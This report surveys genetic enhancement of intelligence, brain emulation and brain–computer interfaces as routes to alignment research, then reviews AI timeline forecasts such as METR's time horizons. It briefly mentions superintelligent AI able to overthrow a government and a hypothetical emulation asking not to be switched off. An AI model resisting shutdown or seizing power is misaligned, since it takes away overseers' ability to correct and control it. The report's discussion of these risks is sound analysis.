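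None of this would produce people more intelligent than Einstein. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, estimate that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to change a trait by one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points. With the 2026 score, the couple would need roughly 600 if its corrected accuracy is right, but clinics can't obtain 600 eggs from one woman.

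### Eggs from stem cells and repeated selection

Couples might be able to get more eggs through in vitro gametogenesis, in which technicians turn an ordinary cell, such as a skin cell, into a stem cell, multiply it and turn the copies into eggs or sperm. Researchers have done this in mice but do not yet have a reliable method for humans. Branwen thought that hundreds of embryos per couple could raise a trait by one or two standard deviations in practice. The table's estimates are lower, at about 12 points for 100 embryos and 16 for 1,000 using the 2026 score. Most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen embryos, but testing each additional embryo costs the same.

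A cleverer way to use the same eggs and sperm is to repeat the selection. Shulman first described iterated embryo selection in 2009, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. It has four steps:

1. Create a number of embryos, read their DNA and keep those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine these to make new embryos.
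4. Repeat, and implant an embryo only after the last round.

Each round replaces a human generation, and Shulman and Bostrom expected one to take about six months. If each round added the 5 points calculated above, ten rounds would add 50 points in about five years. The real gain would be smaller, because selection uses up the variation it works on, and because each round shuffles the DNA again, which separates some of the harmless variants in the score from the useful ones beside them. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, but thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could make them very large.

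The method needs many unrelated donors, since repeated crosses within one family would bring out harmful recessive variants. The child would therefore have little genetic connection to the couple who raised them. Branwen put the cost at $1 million to $100 million, which a programme could spread over many children. The main technical obstacle is still the stem-cell step, and nobody has shown that human cells would stay healthy through ten rounds of it.

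Branwen also describes a shortcut of selecting before the sperm's and egg's DNA combine. A sperm or egg contains some good chromosomes and some bad ones, and their effects largely cancel out. Choosing the best chromosomes individually could add about two standard deviations at once. But nobody can currently read the DNA of a sperm or egg without destroying it.

### Editing embryos

Selection is limited to the combinations of variants that the parents' DNA can produce. Editing would introduce favourable variants directly, using tools such as CRISPR, which cuts or changes DNA at a chosen sequence.

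In a model by Visscher and colleagues, changing ten variants would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%. The risk of depression would fall much less, from 15% to 9%. Changing five variants would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. These effects are large because a few rare variants strongly protect against some diseases, and almost everyone lacks them.

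The paper mentions intelligence as a possible target but does not model it, and the cholesterol result is a poor guide to intelligence. Visscher and colleagues say that a typical variant linked to a complex trait shifts it by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, which for IQ is 0.15 points. A gain of 30 points would therefore require at least 200 changes. If each change had a 1% chance of causing an error elsewhere in the DNA, only 13% of embryos would have no such errors after 200 changes.

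Unlike selection, editing also requires knowing which variants cause the trait. A clinic can select on a variant that has no effect itself, because the causal variant near it is usually inherited with it. Editing the variant that has no effect achieves nothing and may do damage. Visscher and colleagues note that geneticists have confidently identified very few of the variants that cause common diseases. For a trait like IQ, if half the edits hit the wrong variant, the gain halves. For disease, the loss can be worse. In the model for coronary artery disease, ten correct edits cut the risk 32-fold, but if the two strongest variants were wrong, the reduction was only 9.5-fold.

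Laboratories have made versions of CRISPR that carry out dozens of separate edits. Denecke and Korpan (2025), in *How to Make Superbabies*, favour editing stem cells repeatedly in a dish. Technicians could read the cells' DNA after each round and discard the damaged ones, which would remove much of the danger from errors. Denecke estimates that even the data available in early 2025 would allow an IQ between the high 100s and the low 200s. There is not yet a reliable way to turn an edited stem cell into an embryo, an egg or a sperm, so the plan depends on much the same still undeveloped biology as iterated selection.

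### Editing adult brains

Earlier, in 2023, Denecke and Korpan argued that using CRISPR to change the brains of living adults might significantly raise their intelligence. If Anyone Builds It recommends their analysis to biologists who want to work on enhancement. Denecke has said they focused on adults because children would probably grow up too late to help.

The practical difficulties are much greater. Editing an embryo means changing one cell or a few, while a treatment for the brain would have to make hundreds of edits in a large share of its roughly 86 billion neurons. It would first have to cross the blood-brain barrier, the tightly sealed blood vessel walls that keep most large molecules out of the brain. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* points out that ultrasound can help genes across, but getting some genes into some cells is much easier than editing most of the brain. Visscher's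 group gives the brain as an example of a tissue that is hard to reach, and says that editing in living patients currently relies on single genes with large effects, which intelligence does not seem to have.

A more basic problem, raised by another commenter on that post, is that much of the variation in human ability arises while the brain is first developing. If a variant works by guiding how neurons connect before birth, changing it at age 30 may do nothing. Association studies can't show how many variants work this way, because they record only that people born with them score higher. Adult editing is the only genetic route that could fit into ten years, but it has the least evidence behind it.

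### Side effects and extrapolation

Most variants affect more than one trait. Carmi Lab warns that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with a higher risk of anorexia and autism. Wolfram's group checked their score against 20 psychological traits in children aged nine and ten and found mostly favourable results. Children with higher scores had fewer ADHD symptoms, fewer psychotic-like experiences and no more autistic traits than other children. This is reassuring about gains of a few points, but the study comes from the company that sells the score, and the children were too young for many disorders to have appeared.

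Denecke has calculated that a person with the favourable version of each of roughly 20,000 variants would have a predicted IQ of about 1,700. Denecke doesn't think such a person could exist, partly because of the size of the birth canal, and suspects that even an IQ of 300 would require other changes to the body. The calculation mainly shows that adding up the effects of variants can produce predictions far beyond anything people have measured, and it reveals little about gains of 50 points. Visscher's group note in support of addition that most genetic variation in humans and in breeding experiments behaves as if effects add up. But they also warn that a very large change in one trait may produce an embryo that cannot survive.

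Advocates often mention chickens, which are 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. Breeders achieved that over many generations and could see how each one turned out, yet the chickens still have serious health problems. Denecke says breeders accepted those problems for the sake of growth, and that parents would choose differently. But iterated selection in a dish would remove the breeders' main safeguard, because no one would grow up between rounds to show how the changes turned out. Denecke suggests measuring intelligence again in each enhanced generation before going further. That would be much safer but add about 20 years each time.

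### Companies, money and law

Companies already sell embryo selection. The first child screened as an embryo with a polygenic score was born in 2020. Genomic Prediction and Orchid have offered tests for disease risk. Heliospect was the first to offer selection for enhancement, according to Denecke and Korpan, who put the benefit at 3 to 7 IQ points. That agrees with the table's figures for five to ten embryos, before IVF losses. Nobody can yet check such forecasts against adults born after screening, and *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes polygenic screening as experimental, with most of the evidence coming from models.

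The stronger methods have been hard to fund. In early 2025 Denecke said that a promising project to turn stem cells into embryos could not start because nobody would pay $4 million for primate tests. MIRI offers to introduce biologists to funders and regulators, which suggests that the field is still small. Embryo selection can grow through ordinary sales, since IVF patients who already have embryos can buy a test for a few thousand dollars, but iterated selection and large-scale editing need years of spending before there is anything to sell.

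The law also restricts embryo selection much less than heritable editing. Selection is legal in the United States, whereas Britain allows embryo screening only to prevent serious disease, and some countries have no specific rules. Dozens of countries ban heritable editing, and He Jiankui, who announced the birth of two gene-edited girls in China in 2018, went to prison. Public opinion varies between countries, and their policies may eventually diverge. One international survey found 64% support in India for editing embryos to raise intelligence, far more than in any other country it covered. Visscher and colleagues suggest that if some countries allowed it, others might feel pressure to do the same for fear of falling behind.

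### When enhanced adults could start work

Millidge allows 15 to 30 years to develop the whole set of technologies, from eggs grown in the laboratory to artificial wombs, and then at least 20 for the children to grow up. Other estimates of the first part differ widely, but nobody has a way to shorten the second. The last column here adds 21 years for pregnancy and childhood:

| Estimate | What would be ready | When | First 20-year-olds |
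|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with today's scores | Gains of a few points | Now | About 2047 |
| Denecke, early 2025 | Children far above the normal range | In 5–8 years | 2051–2054 |
| Millidge, November 2025 | Selection and editing on a large scale | In 15–30 years | 2061–2076 |
| Visscher and colleagues, January 2025 | Editing of tens or hundreds of variants that cause disease | In about 30 years | About 2076 |

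Denecke's estimate assumes that the stem-cell step works soon and that somebody pays for it. Some people who share the aim are less hopeful. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* began a neuroscience doctorate to enhance human intelligence, expecting results in 15 to 30 years. The commenter later revised this to 50 to 75 years, partly because universities support research that cures disease much more readily than research that improves healthy people. The commenter also left the field to work on AI safety. Another commenter thought that even a method already proven in chimpanzees would need 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and testing before people could use it.

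Twenty is also young for a scientist. Einstein was 26 when he published special relativity, so a realistic date for new ideas about alignment is at least five years later than the dates in the last column. Benson-Tilsen's route through future children has the same delay. On Denecke's schedule, the most optimistic of those for large gains, a pause in AI development would have to last until the mid-2050s. Faster laboratory work, with or without help from AI, could allow the first children to be born sooner, but they would still take twenty years to reach that age.

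## Laboratory results on brain emulation and brain–computer interfaces

A brain emulation would begin as a copy of an adult who has finished school and whose character other people already know, so it would not need twenty years to grow up. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith singles out emulation because operators could copy it and run it fast, whereas other kinds of enhanced human labour are slow and hard to scale. Ten copies running at five times human speed would do 50 person-years of research in a year. He still considers it unwise to count on emulation.

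### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the most recent review of the whole field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. If a user asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent a memory of it, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

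This matters for safety because people would trust an emulation to have the original person's motives, and a program that only sounds like that person might not have them.

### From a brain to a running program

Technicians start by chemically fixing a dead brain, cutting it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photographing every slice with an electron microscope. The images show synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. But they show very little chemistry, so researchers often can't tell which receptors a synapse has or how strongly it acts. Slicing also destroys the brain, so researchers can't go back to take a measurement they later realise they needed.

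A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it to 16 or more times its original width. Ordinary light microscopes can then show the synapses, and dyes can mark up to about 20 kinds of protein. Nobody has tried this on anything close to the size of a human brain, and the gel can distort the tissue.

Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find these mistakes. Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, published alongside the review, reports that checking a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes and a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Google's PATHFINDER software cuts this work about 80-fold. The nonprofit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels, so software is less likely to confuse it with its neighbours. Many specialists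 expect checking to be largely automatic within a few years.

The next step, working out how each cell and connection behaves, is much further from being solved. Researchers would like to record every neuron in a living brain and adjust the model until it produces the same activity. No one has done this for any animal at the speed of individual nerve impulses. Mouse brain tissue scatters light so strongly that microscopes can follow single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will never be able to record every neuron in a human brain. Researchers would instead have to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and then apply those rules to people.

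Finally, a computer runs the model. In one of the simplest versions, a neuron works like a leaky bucket. The neuron adds up incoming signals, loses a fixed share of the total at every time step, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose it loses 10% per step, fires at 1, and gains 0.4 from each signal. Signals in three successive steps bring the total to 0.4, 0.76 and 1.08, so the neuron fires on the third. If the signals come five steps apart, too much leaks away between them and the neuron never fires.

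Researchers test a model by comparing its activity with recordings they did not use to build it, or by connecting it to a simulated body and watching what the body does. They have no agreed standard for what counts as a pass.

### Worms, flies, mice and people

Most of the progress has been in small animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recording of single neurons | What models do |
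|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for several individuals | About half of all neurons | 136 model neurons steer a simulated body towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with checking still under way in 2025 | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch single impulses | Reproduce some eye and swimming reflexes |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for one female brain and one male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Predict feeding and grooming circuits |
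| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million, twice a second | Reproduce small regions of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | About 100 from one probe | Run at full size with guessed wiring |

The most impressive results come from work on the fruit fly. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of a female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons, and a group at Berkeley used it to build a simulation. They fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread through the network. Of the 164 predictions they could compare with experiments, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91% were right. But most of the virtual brain was inactive, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

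In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a copy of the fly's brain to a simulated body. The virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. But according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), it can't form a memory because the model has no rules for changing its connections.

A second map followed in September 2026. It covers a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a single diagram now runs from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), the map contains 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make, with 44 person-years of checking by hand. Two days after publication, a graduate student working with GPT-6 Astra got the virtual fly to move around in the video game Minecraft.

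Many similar demonstrations appeared online. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In one, a fly seems to play a rhythm game. The demonstration's creator said the system was overtrained on a single track, could not play others and made little use of what the fly saw.

Janelia, an American research campus that helped produce the male map, ran a more careful experiment. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, describes how the team connected the nerve cord to a digital body, with a motor neuron for each of 96 leg muscles and sensory neurons for thousands of bristles. When the team prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running down from the brain became active in patterns like those of living flies. Stimulating the same neurons made the digital fly turn.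 The team used machine learning to supply what the wiring map doesn't show, so some of the resemblance to living flies may come from the training.

The best mammalian data come from one mouse that watched videos while standing on a treadmill. Researchers recorded the activity of an estimated 75,909 of its neurons over 14 sessions, according to *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. They then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) published the combined data, which cover about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. By January 2025, people had checked some 1,700 of the long fibres that carry the neurons' output.

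*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a neural network trained on recordings of mouse neurons to predict how they respond to videos. It learned from the neurons' activity and not their wiring, so it is a good simulation of a small piece of brain but isn't an attempt at emulation.

The fragment of human cortex that produced 1.4 petabytes of images came from an operation for epilepsy. It contains about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The first release included 104 fully checked cells, each of which took an expert more than 3.5 hours to check. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people.

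Researchers at Fudan University have run a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. They had no map of the human brain's wiring, so they estimated the connections from medical scans that show only bulk tissue. The experiment shows that computers can run a network of this size, but not that the network works like a brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the review, identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

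### Costs and dates

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published their roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was still largely theoretical. Zanichelli and colleagues measured what has changed since then. Recordings now capture about 100 times as much data per second. The number of neurons that optical methods can record at once has risen from a few thousand to about a million in mice. In 2008 the worm was the only animal with a complete adult wiring map, and now the fly has one too. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project of the 1980s and about $100 in recent work on fish.

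Progress on the models has been slower. Schons thinks an emulation needs at least four things: a wiring diagram, some of the brain's non-neuronal cells and its hormones, accurate activity, and connections that change with experience. No existing model has all four, even for a worm.

Estimates of the cost and time needed to map a mouse brain have fallen quickly. According to Schons, Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimated in 2023 that imaging would cost $200–300 million, that human checking would cost $7–21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. He now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, because of expansion microscopy, protein labels and PATHFINDER. Nobody has yet used these methods together on a whole mouse brain, so his estimate assumes that results from tiny samples will scale up.

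The summary of the review uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse brain map and $100 billion for a human one, or about $14 per mouse neuron and $1.16 per human neuron. Checking alone now costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, though the summary projects a total cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030. Completing a human map in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at present speeds.

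A map is only one part of an emulation. Schons, who led the review, gives his own estimates for the complete job:

| Brain | Cost | Date | How far off he could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | About $100 million | In three to eight years | Not stated |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

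He calls these figures optimistic, and the last two rows depend on success in the first. Sandberg's median forecast for whole brain emulation is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so much more funding could bring the dates forward, but building new laboratories and training staff would take years.

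Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality, because it would combine data from many brains. This is a serious problem for using emulations to do alignment research, because a generic emulation would have no track record to judge it by.

### Copies and speed

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that running one human emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Memory is a tighter limit than calculation, since the state of some 170 trillion synapses takes up 3 to 5 million gigabytes and each chip holds 80. At $2 per chip per hour, an emulation running on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour.

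It could run at perhaps five times human speed. Beyond that, the chips could not update their neurons and exchange signals before the next step, which comes every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. Even at five times human speed, an hour of thought would cost $8,000, 40 times the wage of an expert paid $200 an hour. The ten fast copies in the earlier example would cost about $3.5 billion a year.

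The author relied heavily on Claude for the arithmetic. The result also depends on how much biological detail an emulation needs. Carlsmith once estimated that about 10^15 calculations per second might be enough to match what a brain does, hundreds of times fewer than this model requires. Chips will also get cheaper. But making emulations cheap enough to run in large numbers by leaving out most of the biology makes it harder to trust that they are faithful copies.

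### Whether wiring determines behaviour

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of it. This is partly because a crawling worm bends and twists so much that software loses track of its neurons, which makes recording difficult. The wiring is also an incomplete guide to how signals travel. Researchers activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and measured the effect on others across 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the diagram did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on distant cells without a synapse. Worms with identical genes can differ in 40–50% of their synaptic connections and still behave in much the same way.

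The Berkeley fly model is the best evidence that behavior can be emulated from a wiring diagram, since it got so much right about feeding and grooming with that and a simple rule for each neuron. But these are inborn actions that last seconds. Alignment research takes months and depends on learning and memory, which change the connections between neurons.

To model those changes, scientists would have to watch the same synapses over hours and days, but the microscopes that resolve synapses well enough destroy the tissue. Small chemical differences can have large effects. For example, common sedatives impair memory, and antidepressants alter emotional reactions. The LessWrong analysis infers that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably still speak coherently, but that its personality would drift, as if it were permanently on drugs.

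It is also uncertain whether anyone can read a memory from a preserved brain. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes emulation, helps run a competition with a $100,000 prize for the first real demonstration. A winning demonstration would show that at least some of what makes a person an individual survives in the tissue.

### Partial emulations and brain-like AI

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that anyone working towards an emulation will first learn to reproduce parts of what makes brains intelligent. AI developers could use those parts immediately, without waiting for a complete emulation. The research would then do harm at every stage except the last, which most projects never reach, so an unfinished project could be worse than no project.

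The same essay criticises the use of machine learning to fill gaps in the data, because it is easier to train a component that works than one that works the way the human original did. An emulation patched this way might match a person for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else, with abilities that came partly from a brain and values that nobody had checked.

Byrnes accepts much of this but makes an exception for wiring maps. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he argues that small studies have already measured most of what a map could reveal about how the cortex learns, so a complete map would add little danger. It could, however, reveal a great deal about the innate drives below the cortex, where he thinks human kindness originates. That region contains a few thousand specialised groups of neurons, and scientists characterise about ten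 a year, so characterising them all would take centuries at that pace. A map would show which groups to study first.

The essay's author replied that people have often justified risky AI research by its expected benefit to alignment, with bad results. Byrnes's proposal is more specific than most because it concerns motives, not the learning algorithm. It would also be useful even if nobody ever finished an emulation, because alignment researchers could apply what they learned about human drives to AI.

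### The moral status of an emulation

An accurate emulation of a person might be able to suffer. Nobody knows how to check, because scientists don't understand how firing neurons produce consciousness. Mineault is confident that the virtual flies feel nothing, but that would be much harder to believe of a human emulation that asked not to be switched off.

If emulations have the moral standing of people, operators could not treat them as software. Deleting a copy might amount to killing someone, and keeping one at work on alignment without its consent would be slavery. The first emulations would be the most likely to have faulty learning rules, and they would have to live with the faults while engineers looked for them. One way to cut running costs is to train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, but generating the training data could mean putting the emulation through years of experience.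 The original person also has to agree to a scan that destroys their brain.

Emulation is attractive largely because people could copy, pause and restore a mind, but these acts would need the strongest justification if the mind were a person. An emulation might consent to some of them, and the person it was copied from might have consented beforehand, though a generic emulation would have no such person to ask.

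### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface connects a living brain to a machine, usually through implanted electrodes. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that high-bandwidth interfaces could arrive long before brain emulation and might help with alignment.

So far, brain–computer interfaces have mainly restored abilities that patients had lost. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the brain. By 2025, three people with paralysed limbs in one of its trials had used the device for more than 4,900 hours in total, recently averaging 6.5 hours a day. They move a cursor by thought at up to 8 bits per second, which is like picking the right one of 256 targets every second. In one patient, some of the threads slipped out of place, and the company had to adjust the software. Surgeons have also recorded from 272 neurons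 in the prefrontal cortex of five people and found signals that revealed the sounds of a word before the person spoke it.

For someone who can't move, 8 bits per second is a huge gain, but linguists estimate that ordinary speech already conveys about 39 bits per second. Speaking speed also doesn't usually limit a researcher. A mathematician stuck on a proof has nothing to transmit yet, and a faster connection to a computer would deliver search results or an AI's answers sooner without making them easier to understand.

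To improve reasoning itself, an implant would have to change how the brain holds and combines ideas, or add circuits that the brain could learn to use. That would require writing precise signals into very large numbers of neurons. In animals, researchers can use light to switch chosen neurons on and off, but the method requires genetically changing the cells and is not yet usable in people for this purpose. The electrical and magnetic stimulation that doctors use instead affects large groups of neurons at once. The essayist who argues against emulation research would welcome a way to raise human intelligence but doesn't see how an interface could do it.

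## Forecasts of the time available, and what they imply for investment

On the most optimistic published schedules, the first human brain emulation would run in the late 2040s, and the first strongly enhanced children would turn twenty in the early 2050s. Several prominent forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human researchers within about one to three years. If they are right, neither emulations nor enhanced adults will exist in time unless somebody slows AI development. But such forecasts have recently moved by a year or more within months, so the methods behind them deserve examination.

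### METR's task-length measurements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has skilled people do a large set of mostly software tasks and records how long each one takes. It then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models usually fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person ten hours, but it couldn't necessarily replace that person for a day.

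The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, horizons would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, a 74-fold increase, after a little over six doublings, or about 22 months.

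The trend is better established than the horizons. Sometimes only a few people attempted a task, or nobody finished it and METR had to estimate how long it would take a person. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the present pace, that would shift the date of any horizon by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could also change the doubling time.

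Equal steps on METR's chart may also represent unequal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

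A more serious problem is that some research work can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a direction for alignment research is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

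Company data also suggest shorter horizons in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the METR-based estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general capability score, and critics object that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap this large is good reason not to treat a horizon as the length of project a company can hand over to AI.

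### From measurements to dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) on 10 November 2026. It forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. The forecasters all expect this in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

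They used several methods:

| Method | Predicted date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
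| Extend the extra speed-up that comes with each point on a general capability score | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match the latest estimate of AI's effect on research | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. Several use information from one company, Anthropic, and the forecasters' most important evidence was an outside estimate of how much AI is speeding up research there. That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other forecasters can't check that evidence.

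The group has also made errors in both directions. Its AI 2027 scenario overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure that a later preliminary analysis raised to 75%. The group's newer model underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2026, its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's November estimate implied.

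AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single revision. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained that such dates are unstable partly because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

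Forecasters outside the group have also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called this much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that model was 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the current horizon, from which a forecast starts, can be very uncertain.

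Geoffrey Irving bases his forecast on his own judgement rather than a trend line. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. In an interview with Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours, recorded in June 2026, he said that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. In his October essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he gave a wider range for the time that matters, writing that people's actions over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome. His estimate is useful as the view of someone who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, but others have no calculation to test.

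Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects less time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a realistic possibility.

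### The case for slower change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. In medicine, for instance, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators changed how they work. The researchers do not give a date for superintelligence.

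To support part of their argument, they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, because most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified answers. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The results are directly relevant to forecasts that depend on AI taking over research, but they apply only to the agents tested. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer agents.

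Society's slow adoption of AI gives safety researchers less extra time than it may seem. A hospital can take ten years to adopt a new system, but a dangerous AI could exist long before most hospitals use it. The time available for a safer route ends when somebody can build an AI that people cannot control. Slow institutions also delay some of the alternatives, especially genetic enhancement.

### How soon a new paradigm could arrive

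Some people expect more time because they think today's methods will not reach human-level AI. In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would be enough. They answered before the models and measurements of 2026, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. They could still be right, and the time available would then depend on how long it took to find a new approach.

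The blogger Scott Alexander argues that this might not be long. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he lists the breakthroughs behind today's chatbots, including modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough was a years ago, then

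chance of waiting more than t further years = a / (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance that an equally important advance will take more than another nine years. The chance that it will arrive within three years is 25% (1 − 9/12). Deep learning is sixteen years old, so an advance as important as that has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years.

A new paradigm might be less useful at first, as the transformer was in the five years between its invention and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that companies spent most of those years building up computing power, which they already have. He also expects the growing number of AI researchers, and later AI itself, to bring the next breakthrough sooner than Lindy's Law predicts. Lindy's Law is crude, since it uses only the age of the last breakthrough, but it shows that needing a new paradigm does not by itself guarantee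 that advanced AI is decades away.

The expected wait for a safer paradigm is longer than the wait for the next paradigm of any kind. Alexander's breakthroughs only had to make AI work better. A replacement chosen for safety must also be easier to understand or to prove safe, so fewer discoveries will qualify. If one new paradigm in five is safer than the present one, and paradigms arrive at a steady rate, the average wait for a safer one is five times as long, and there is an 80% chance that the next one is no safer. The one-in-five figure is invented, but the average wait will be longer as long as some new paradigms are no safer.

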